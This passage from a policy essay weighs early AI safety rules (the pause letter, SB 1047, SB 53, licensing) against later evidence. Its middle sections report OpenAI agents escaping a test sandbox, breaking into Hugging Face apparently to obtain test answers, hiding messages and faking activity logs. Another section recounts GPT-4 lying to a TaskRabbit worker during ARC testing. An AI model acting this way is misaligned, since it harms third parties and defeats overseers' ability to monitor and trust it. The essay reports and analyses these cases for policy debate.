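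This record counts against predictions that any frontier law would drive developers away. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, which demanded more, and no evidence about licensing.

In 2026 the most common complaint about SB 53 was that it did too little. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The law did not cover the incident, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The likely reason is the law's definition of a reportable incident, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

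The following month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that found compliance ruinous would be unlikely to ask for more of it, though OpenAI also had its reputation to repair, so the request doesn't prove that the law is good. Much also depends on how California carries out the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, expects those choices to matter well beyond the state.

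### Benefits that need no catastrophe

Critics who say the money would have bought nothing must assume that a rule is useful only when it prevents a disaster. Incident reports are the clearest exception, because an official who learns about a minor failure at one company can warn the others, even if the failure would never have led to anything worse.

California's later case against OpenAI shows what officials miss without such reports. The state's attorney general sued the company in November 2026, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed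 only 27. The state had opened an investigation and issued a subpoena before suing.

California brought the case under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so critics can fairly say that existing law gives the state a remedy against a company that misleads the public. But investigators usually need a reason to start looking, and a reporting duty would have given them the information earlier and at less expense, though only if it defined incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. SB 1047's definition included models acting without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, provided the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

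Whistleblower protection can also help before anyone is hurt, because it lets an employee who knows that a company has misreported its tests say so. The benefit depends on who qualifies, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, worried that SB 1047's protections were broad enough for people to abuse.

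Reports on harmless models would also have given officials practice and evidence. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and drew on the responses in its proposed rule. Regular test results would have helped settle arguments like the one over OpenAI's biology experiment, where outsiders had to rely on a single study that the company designed. A well-documented finding that a model is not dangerous is useful because it gives legislators grounds to raise a threshold.

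Nobody has measured these benefits, and they could be small. A report is useless if no official has the time or skill to read it, and a company can fill a safety plan with vague promises. But if 15 companies each spent $100,000 a year on required reporting, the total would be $1.5 million, and a modest improvement in what the government knows could justify that cost.

The same benefits can't justify licensing, because a government can get test results, incident reports and experienced staff from a transparency rule. Licensing adds the power to refuse permission, and if every model is harmless, refusing can only do harm. So Narayanan and Kapoor could consistently support transparency and reject licences. An audited safety plan falls between the two. It costs more than a transparency rule, but outside auditors can catch false claims that a company's own reports would repeat.

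A pause is the hardest proposal to defend on these grounds. Its supporters called in an open letter for six months to write shared, independently audited safety protocols, which might have been useful even if the next models were harmless. But by August 2024 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each written a safety plan without stopping work. Those plans were not the protocols the letter described, but the companies could have negotiated shared ones while they continued training.

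## Were the rules aimed at later models, and did those prove dangerous?

When critics point out that GPT-4 and its contemporaries caused no catastrophe, people who backed the early rules reply that those models were never the target. They say the rules were meant for models more capable than any that existed when the rules were proposed. If so, the record of the models released in 2025 and 2026 matters most.

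### The target in the early texts

The wording of the pause letter fits this reply. The Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", so the pause didn't cover GPT-4. It quoted OpenAI as saying that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and answered, "That point is now." But the letter was partly about the present. The institute also asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away jobs, and people could already use GPT-4 for some of that.

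*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that Howard criticised in July 2023, said that the models then in use posed risks but did "not yet appear to possess dangerous capabilities" of the severe kind it described. Its four examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, hacking on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception. It advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models could have such capabilities. As a first way to identify those models, it suggested looking for training runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure that Biden and Wiener later used.

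Anderljung and colleagues wanted the rules to cover models that could be dangerous, including some that would turn out not to be. They gave three reasons why regulators could not simply wait for a model to reveal itself:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's average error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, have sometimes appeared quite suddenly. Other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps really are. Users also discover new abilities after release, for example by asking a model to reason step by step.
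- **Unreliable safeguards.** Users find ways round a model's refusals, and a harmful request can look just like an innocent one.
- **Proliferation.** Running a model costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. Copies spread when developers publish the weights, thieves steal them or rivals reproduce the work.

They proposed that developers assess a model's risks before release, and that a model posing little risk could be released without restrictions. They therefore expected the rules to apply to some harmless models and allow their release.

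A year later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1047 as a response to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Opponents criticized the bill for this. Eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

One supporter of the bill predicted in 2024 that the first models it covered, such as GPT-5, would probably be safe. The supporter was counting on the bill's early exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, and would have opposed the bill if developers of clearly safe models could not rely on that exemption. The supporter expected that perhaps three companies at a time would have to test a new model from scratch, and that developers of weaker models could rely on those companies' results. The bill's duties would start to have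 a real effect only when a model failed the tests, possibly well above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June 2024. A company whose model passed every test would then still have had to maintain its safety plan and pay for audits. The supporter regretted the change because they thought it added cost without adding safety. The bill's drafters were aiming at dangerous successors, but the version that reached Newsom had no exemption for harmless models above the threshold.

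### Why legislate before the danger exists?

The most practical reason to aim rules at later models is that laws take a long time. SB 1047 would have taken effect eleven months after Wiener introduced it, and compulsory audits would have started a year after that. If California's legislators had waited until April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous to release widely, and had then moved at the same speed, their law would have taken effect in about March 2027 and the audits would have begun in 2028. The EU was slower. The Commission published its draft AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until August 2026.

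A second reason is practice. In 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a model without knowing whether it needed them. The company explained in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that acting early let it develop, test and refine the safeguards "before we needed them". Officials who have to read test results or inspect a laboratory could also benefit from early practice.

Some campaigners apply this argument to a pause. They say nobody can halt an industry at the exact moment it becomes dangerous, and that a government that has paused an industry once will find it easier the next time. Others doubt this because, although governments learned a lot from the lockdowns of 2020, many voters became less willing to accept another one. An early pause with no visible benefit might also make voters less willing to accept a later one. This is a serious objection to a pause, but a much weaker one to a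 reporting duty, which most voters would never notice.

The third reason is that nobody can recall published weights. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a developer may learn how important it was to contain a model only after others have copied it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them online. Rivals can also reproduce a model without a leak. An open version of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, appeared about two years after the original. Anderljung and colleagues thought a gap of one to two years was common, though they warned that their examples might not be typical.

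But if rivals can reproduce a model within two years without its weights, keeping the weights private delays them by at most two years, and the benefit depends on what people do with that time.

### Where the reply fails

Organisations whose proposals would have covered existing models can't reply that their rules were aimed at later ones. The Center for AI Safety and The Future Society both suggested thresholds low enough to cover Llama 2. They need a different defence, such as that a threshold must start low to remain useful as algorithms improve. The EU's upper tier is a mixed case because it covers GPT-4, but only after a long delay.

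The reply also supports the pause letter less than the letter's wording suggests. A six-month pause starting in March 2023 would have delayed models that were in training or about to be, such as Gemini Ultra, and those caused no known catastrophe either. The models that alarmed people in 2026 were three years away, so the pause could have made them safer only if the protocols written during it were still in use.

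A deeper problem is that supporters can give the same reply after every generation of models. If GPT-4 proves harmless, they can say the danger lies in its successor, and if that proves harmless too, in the one after. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan raised a similar worry about the policies. They asked people who want extraordinary restrictions to say where they would stop, and whether they would ban open weights, require approval for every new model or limit researchers' movement between countries. If those people can't say, Kapoor and Narayanan expect their demands to grow with each generation.

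The reply is testable only if some observation would count against it. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence, because most advocates never said one was likely that soon. Measured capability is a better test, with OpenAI's biology experiment with GPT-4 as a starting point, and it doesn't require waiting for a disaster. If later models had become much better at other work while their scores on tests of help with weapons and hacking stayed flat, that would have been good evidence against the reply. It would also have counted against the reply if models had stayed within their instructions as reliably as before while companies gave them more freedom to act.

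Anderljung and colleagues named the capabilities they feared but gave no date for them and no way to measure them. Their warning about the next generation, taken literally, looks premature. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it released in February 2025, and found that the model did not need the stronger safeguards. If the warning was about the next two or three generations, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports it better.

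### Biological safeguards in 2025

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with such safeguards, which were meant to stop people using it for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to make the weights harder to steal. The company had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards and said it might remove them later. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Opus 4 had not technically passed the threshold, but that Anthropic could not rule out that it needed the protection.

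OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI placed it in the "High" category for biological and chemical risk, which applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this and called the decision precautionary. One employee, quoted in Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the safeguards.

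In August, OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5, the model that SB 1047's supporter had expected to be safe. The supporter may still have been right, since OpenAI had not shown that GPT-5 was dangerous. But a company that treated its model as high-risk would have found it hard to swear, as the exemption required, that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. One of the first models to need the exemption might therefore not have qualified for it.

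These decisions show uncertainty and caution more than danger. No known attack followed from any of the three models, and a company may be unable to rule out a capability because its tests are not good enough. A warning that a product may be dangerously powerful can also serve as advertising. Still, Anthropic reported that its safeguards added moderate computing costs and that its filters might sometimes block legitimate questions. In early 2024 OpenAI had described GPT-4's help with biological threats as mild at most, but by mid-2025 both companies thought serious help was plausible enough to pay for safeguards against it.

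### The restricted release of Mythos

The evidence on hacking is stronger. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, its technical and safety report on a model, without putting the model on sale.

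This capability was demonstrated in a way that the biological findings of 2025 were not, because a programmer can check whether a reported flaw exists, but nobody can safely test whether a novice could finish a biological weapon. Still, finding a flaw does no damage by itself, and Anthropic's partners were using the model to make software safer. The restriction was a precaution because other people might misuse the same ability.

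The federal government also soon took precautions. Under export controls, Anthropic suspended access to the successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. These decisions reflect what officials feared and are not evidence that anyone had used the models to cause harm.

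### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company on a large scale without anyone telling them to, the first time on public record that a leading developer's models had done so. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. Agents running on the models got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. According to Mission Local's account of the outside investigation, about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. They hid messages to one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

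KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face noticed and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own experiment. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to California's complaint. Hugging Face said publicly that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but that no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected, Xinhua reported.

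That harmed a third party, but it was far from a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died, and no public estimate of the damage comes close to SB 1047's $500 million or to the $1 billion in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53. The event is closer in kind than in size to the harms these bills described. SB 1047's definition of critical harm had a category for criminal conduct by models acting with little human oversight. A policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state doing the same thing would probably have broken federal computer-crime law. The faked logs also resemble the fourth capability on Anderljung and colleagues' list, "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation".

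OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had removed their filters, so the test is weak evidence of how a model with its safeguards on would treat an ordinary user. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had just been released, but the more capable one was a research prototype that OpenAI said it never meant to release. Some outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" tier of OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to stop development until it has better controls. Nolan reports that OpenAI has not confirmed this.

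The public record may also be incomplete. OpenAI let the outside investigators examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Mission Local lists other cases, disclosed by Anthropic and Meta, in which agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May.

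California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That reply may help OpenAI in court, but it doesn't support the argument that the early warnings were baseless, because it means the problem extends beyond one careless company.

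| Case | Demonstrated capability | Precaution | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Serious help with weapons not established | Stronger safeguards against misuse and theft | None |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025 | Serious help to novices not established | "High" risk category, with extra safeguards | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Thousands of serious flaws found in widely used software | Access for selected partners only | None documented at the announcement |
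| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Escape from a test environment and a break-in at another company | Isolation, which failed; OpenAI later deactivated the prototype | Five customer datasets accessed |

### Could the rules have followed the evidence?

Sceptics can fairly say that nothing in the table is a catastrophe and that lawmakers were free to respond once the evidence was in. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the break-in that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that he blamed for the incident. Newsom's office said SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

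Ball has proved partly right. He doubted that governments would stand by for 6 to 18 months while dangerous models appeared, and the federal government intervened about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

But Nolan described it as acting "with few rules or transparency". Kapoor and Narayanan had warned against this kind of intervention, which bypasses normal lawmaking. Waiting for evidence did not spare developers from restrictions, and those they got were less predictable than SB 1047's would have been. An earlier state law might not have prevented this, since a president could still have used export controls.

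Supporters reply that the first serious incidents came before most of the binding rules could be enforced. SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents broke into Hugging Face, but a state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The European Commission could not enforce its rules for another few weeks, and New York's law would not apply until 2027. The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to publish them and let investigators in.

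Wiener told Mission Local that events had vindicated him against his critics. He believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have advanced California's AI policy by about two years. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI thought that mandatory audits and other duties could have helped prevent such incidents.

Wiener's claim is plausible with respect to reporting, because SB 1047's definition of an incident included models acting without a user's request. The bill also required that an incident increase the risk of a critical harm. Lawyers could have argued about whether this one did, but an incident could qualify without anyone being hurt.

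It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. The agents escaped during a test of dangerous capabilities, a kind of test SB 1047 would have required. An annual audit might have led someone to ask about the irregularities OpenAI had seen in May, but it could easily have missed the weakness in the test environment.

Critics who called loss of control "science fiction" were wrong, but Wiener's wider claim of victory goes too far. Ball's narrower claim, that the bill was premature for the models of 2024, has held up better, because the break-in came 22 months after the veto and was far less serious than the harms the bill was written to prevent.

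### Resilience or restriction?

Many sceptics also think that restricting models is the wrong kind of protection, even against real dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a restriction depends on a single chokepoint. They estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so a restriction can protect people for only that long. Governments that wanted longer protection would have to control open weights and perhaps even paid access to capable models. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train such models, the protection would fail at once, and a society that had relied on it would be unprepared.

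Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is cybersecurity. When worms, programs that spread from computer to computer, did billions of dollars of damage on the early internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Instead, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and repaired software faster. For years, tools that automatically search programs for flaws have far outperformed unaided humans. These tools are free to download and have helped defenders a great deal.

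Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this did some harm. For a while, teenagers could knock major websites offline. The two expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and they want governments to pay for testing and repairs. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They also concede that the US government has done little of this so far. This is a serious weakness in the case for relying on resilience, which depends on governments building these defences.

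In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a former OpenAI board member, offers a way to combine the two approaches. Toner separates rules about the most advanced models at any time from rules about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Regulators can keep track of the most advanced models because training them takes enormous computing clusters. But a fixed ability gets cheaper every year, until a model that once needed such a cluster runs on a laptop with a good gaming chip. Preventing everyone from getting that ability would take more and more surveillance and work less and less well.

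Society does get an "adaptation buffer", Toner's term for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its spread to everyone. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open release, and researchers by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Governments and companies then have to use that time, for example by securing infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment.

Project Glasswing came close to this idea in practice, since Anthropic temporarily held back a model so that its partners could repair software. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The two sides are therefore closer on misuse than their slogans suggest, and they disagree mainly about how long a restriction should last and whether a government should be able to impose it.

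The break-in also gave advocates of openness an argument. Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own computers to help fight off the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety needed "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. A strict ban on open weights could have deprived the company of a useful tool. But Delangue's company depends on open models, and one incident can't show that openness helps defenders more than attackers overall.

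The debate over open weights also has little to do with how the attack began. The agents belonged to the developer, not to an outsider misusing a published model, and one of the models had never been released. A ban on releasing that model would have changed nothing, and neither would an open rival a few months behind. The relevant rules cover how developers secure their tests, monitor their agents and report failures. Toner says the argument for adaptation does not extend to AI systems that escape human control, because people have little experience of adapting to that.

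### The same reply in 2026

Two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Zvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

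Clark signed, although in 2024 he had been sceptical of a worldwide halt. Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, also signed. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one "would be negligent". He did not say that SB 1047 had been right. Zvi, who had supported SB 1047, wrote that until the break-in he too would have called a forced slowdown premature.

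The statement is a new version of the successor-model reply, since the danger again lies in systems that do not exist yet. Its request is much smaller than the pause letter's, so less harm would follow if the signers were wrong. But it has the same weakness, because the signers as a group did not say when they expected the danger or what would show that they were mistaken. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, came closer in his own comment, writing that many experts considered an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, plausible within two years. That gives critics a date to check, the middle of 2028.

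## Could anyone have known, and does a harmless outcome show the rules were a mistake?

The second reply from supporters of the early rules is that nobody in 2023 could have known that GPT-4 and its contemporaries would cause no catastrophe. This reply would hold even if no later model had alarmed anyone. Critics judge the rules by the outcome, which legislators could not yet see when they had to decide.

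A decision should be judged by what people could have known when they made it. Taking a taxi home after drinking isn't a mistake just because the roads turn out to be empty, and driving home drunk is still a bad decision if the driver arrives safely. The same standard applies to developers. In June 2023, US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the leak of its first LLaMA model. They told the company that it "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, from Senator Hawley's office. If they were right, Meta was careless, even though no known catastrophe followed.

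The reply does not refute the outcome version of the critics' argument, because the drinker could still have saved the taxi fare. It applies only to the further inference that, because the rule would have prevented nothing, it was a mistake to want it. It also works only if fearing the danger was reasonable given the evidence people had at the time.

### What OpenAI's tests had shown

The best evidence available in March 2023 came from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report published with the model. After GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to law, to look for harmful behaviour. They tested early versions of the model, including one with few safeguards.

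Some testers examined whether GPT-4 could help people seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to ordinary search engines and found that GPT-4 sometimes shortened the research by several hours without loss of accuracy. It could also criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials. But many answers were too vague to use, longer ones tended to contain more errors, and the testers could not get it to design a new biochemical substance. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon, because a builder would also need equipment and materials that are hard to get.

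The cybersecurity experts similarly found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code and write convincing phishing emails if given facts about the target. But it was poor at turning a flaw into a working attack.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread by itself. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then gave it tasks such as installing a language model on a new server. In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. But ARC found the model ineffective overall at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

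All of this suggested that GPT-4 could not cause a catastrophe, but the tests had large gaps. ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI excluded custom fine-tuning and image input from its report, and called the experts' work "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The same method might have worked for a poison. Nor could anyone test what GPT-4 would be able to do with tools that did not exist yet.

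The experts' impressions were also uncertain evidence of what GPT-4 could do. They thought it saved time and would be most useful to people without scientific training, but OpenAI's controlled experiment the following January supported neither impression.

On 22 March 2023, the day the pause letter appeared, Willison quoted Clark as saying that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface". Clark expected users to discover the model's capabilities together over the coming years, so he thought nobody yet knew the full range of plausible harms.

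That uncertainty shrank fairly quickly. In August 2023, after further tests of GPT-4 and Claude, ARC's evaluators reported that they thought it highly unlikely that casual users without access to fine-tuning could get either model close to surviving and spreading by itself, though they saw many ways to make such agents more capable. The two experiments on biological weapons followed early in 2024. "Nobody could know" was therefore a much better defence for signing the pause letter in March 2023 than for wanting to restrict GPT-4-class models a year later. It was still a fair defence of SB 1047, which covered only larger models that nobody had tested.

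### How the predictions of 2023 turned out

If the outcome really was unknowable, people who predicted it correctly were just lucky. That makes it worth checking what they predicted and why.

Jeffrey Ladish made one of the few alarmed forecasts with numbers in it, to support his view that the government should stop the release of Llama 2. He thought the model could cause millions of dollars of damage, and that it was more likely to cause over $1 billion than under $1 million. Nothing in the public record comes near $1 billion, which is twice SB 1047's damage threshold. The true total could still exceed $1 million, since nobody can trace most scams to a particular model. The forecast has done badly, although one outcome can't strictly refute a claim about which of two results is more likely.

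Other warnings are harder to check against what happened. The material published by Hawley's and Blumenthal's offices warned of misuse but gave no date or scale for it. OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how its release of GPT-4 would affect competition between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI released the model without that delay, so nobody can test the prediction.

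In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) answered the pause letter with a list of failed prophecies, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would die of famine in the 1970s. Bailey chose only warnings that failed, which weakens the list as evidence. People who advised delaying regulation have also been wrong. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

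Bailey's better argument was that GPT-4 could reason about a topic only when prompted, and that even the Microsoft researchers most impressed by it thought a complete general intelligence was a long way off. Another sceptical argument of the period was that the best language models could not replace a junior programmer, even though they had learned from hundreds of thousands of programming tutorials. They were therefore unlikely to carry out a long plan for mass murder, which they had no tutorials to learn from.

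These were good reasons, and anyone could check them at the time, but they were about the models of 2023 and went out of date. METR, a research group that grew out of ARC's evaluation team, measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human programmer. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 could manage tasks of about 4 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could manage tasks of about 12 hours, about 180 times as long. Sceptics who expected later systems to remain as limited as GPT-4 were wrong.

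Robin Hanson, an economist whom Bailey quotes, argued that future AI systems might fail in new ways, and that there was little point in designing controls before anyone knew what those failures would look like. His prediction has held up better. California's SB 53 partly supports it, because the law's definition of a reportable incident did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, though SB 1047's older, broader definition might have.

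Events have more directly tested a forecast in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, for example, they expected its owners to shut it down immediately and redesign it. OpenAI's agents behaved rather like that robot when they broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to a test. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, but only after the agents had reached another company's data. Narayanan and Kapoor were broadly right about how a developer would respond, but too confident that it would respond before the system harmed anyone else.

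It is therefore too strong to say that nobody could have known GPT-4 and Llama 2 would be harmless. Sceptics expected them to be and gave sound reasons in advance. Many advocates of regulation, including Anderljung and colleagues, agreed with them about the models of the time. So the ex ante reply gives little support to proposals that would have covered Llama 2. It is much more persuasive about later models, because nobody had comparable evidence about those. Both the sceptics who expected them to stay weak and the people who expected the next one to be catastrophic were guessing.

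### When a precaution is worth its cost

A government that can't know the outcome can still compare the cost of a rule with the losses it might prevent. On this approach, the rule is worth adopting if

p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe without the rule, e is the share of that risk the rule removes, L is the loss the catastrophe would cause, and C is the cost of the rule. All four must cover the same period, such as a year. The left-hand side is the loss the rule prevents on average.

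Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $200 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $500 billion of damage. That damage is equivalent to about 50,000 deaths at $10 million each, which is close to the values American regulators use. A fifth of $500 billion is $100 billion, and $200 million is 0.2 percent of that. The rule is therefore worth its cost if the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is above 0.2 percent, or one in 500.

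The break-even probability varies enormously with the kind of rule. The table keeps L at $500 billion. All its figures are invented except the cost of the reporting duty, which is the $1.5 million that 15 companies would pay at $100,000 each.

| Rule | Cost in a year (C) | Share of risk removed (e) | Break-even probability (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $1.5 million | 0.03 | 0.01% |
| Audited safety plan | $200 million | 0.2 | 0.2% |
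| Pause | $20 billion | 0.2 | 20% |

A good rule will usually look like a waste afterwards. If the true risk is 2 percent a year, the safety plan in the table prevents an average of $2 billion in losses a year, ten times what it costs. Yet it averts a catastrophe in only 0.4 percent of years (2 percent multiplied by 0.2), or once in 250 years on average. In the other 249 years, a critic could truthfully say the rule made no difference to whether a catastrophe happened.

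Such calculations are often weakest in their estimate of e, which advocates of a rule tend to take for granted. Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, wrote in the 2024 blog post *In Support of SB 1047* that he expected the bill to help most if AI's dangers grew gradually enough for governments to respond. He conceded that to someone who feared a sudden takeover, the bill might look like tissue paper in front of a tank. Suppose three-quarters of the risk comes from sudden takeovers, which the rule doesn't prevent, and the rule removes a fifth of the rest. Then e falls to 0.05, and the break-even probability rises from 0.2 percent to 0.8 percent.

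A rule might even increase the risk. A commenter on Aaronson's post predicted that companies would all file nearly identical safety plans, because the best defence in court would be to have done what everyone else did. If the shared plan had a flaw, every company would fail in the same way. Howard's fear that licensing would concentrate power is a similar objection on a larger scale. If such critics are right, e is negative and no probability of catastrophe, however high, would justify the rule. The argument is then about how the rule works, and GPT-4's harmlessness is irrelevant to it.

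### What a few quiet years can teach

Three years without a catastrophe are some evidence that AI is safe. How strong that evidence is depends on how large a risk someone expected beforehand.

Suppose a person again starts from even odds, this time between no risk of catastrophe and a risk of 10 percent a year. If the risk is 10 percent, the probability of three years without a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. After three such years, they should reduce their confidence in the 10 percent hypothesis to 0.729 divided by 1.729, or about 42 percent. If the hypothesis had instead been a risk of 0.2 percent a year, their confidence in it would still be almost 50 percent.

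| Annual risk, if AI is risky | Chance of three quiet years | Confidence in that risk afterwards (from 50%) | Quiet years needed to reduce it to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 11% | about 4 |
| 10% | 73% | 42% | 28 |
| 2% | 94% | 48% | about 146 |
| 0.2% | 99.4% | 49.9% | about 1,470 |

A few years without a disaster are strong evidence against confident predictions of an early one, but almost no evidence against small risks. A risk too small to show up in a few years can easily be large enough to justify a precaution. In the safety plan example, an annual risk of just over 0.2 percent was enough to justify the rule.

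The table also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which favors the critics. If the danger comes only from models with abilities that GPT-4 lacked, the years without harm before those models appeared provide almost no evidence about it.

Casper and colleagues compare AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. They argue that the run of successes led people to neglect warnings. If each flight had carried a 5 percent chance of losing the shuttle, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been about 63 percent. Engineers had better evidence of the risk than the number of safe landings, because they had already found damage to the booster seals after several shuttle flights. The failure of such a seal destroyed Challenger.

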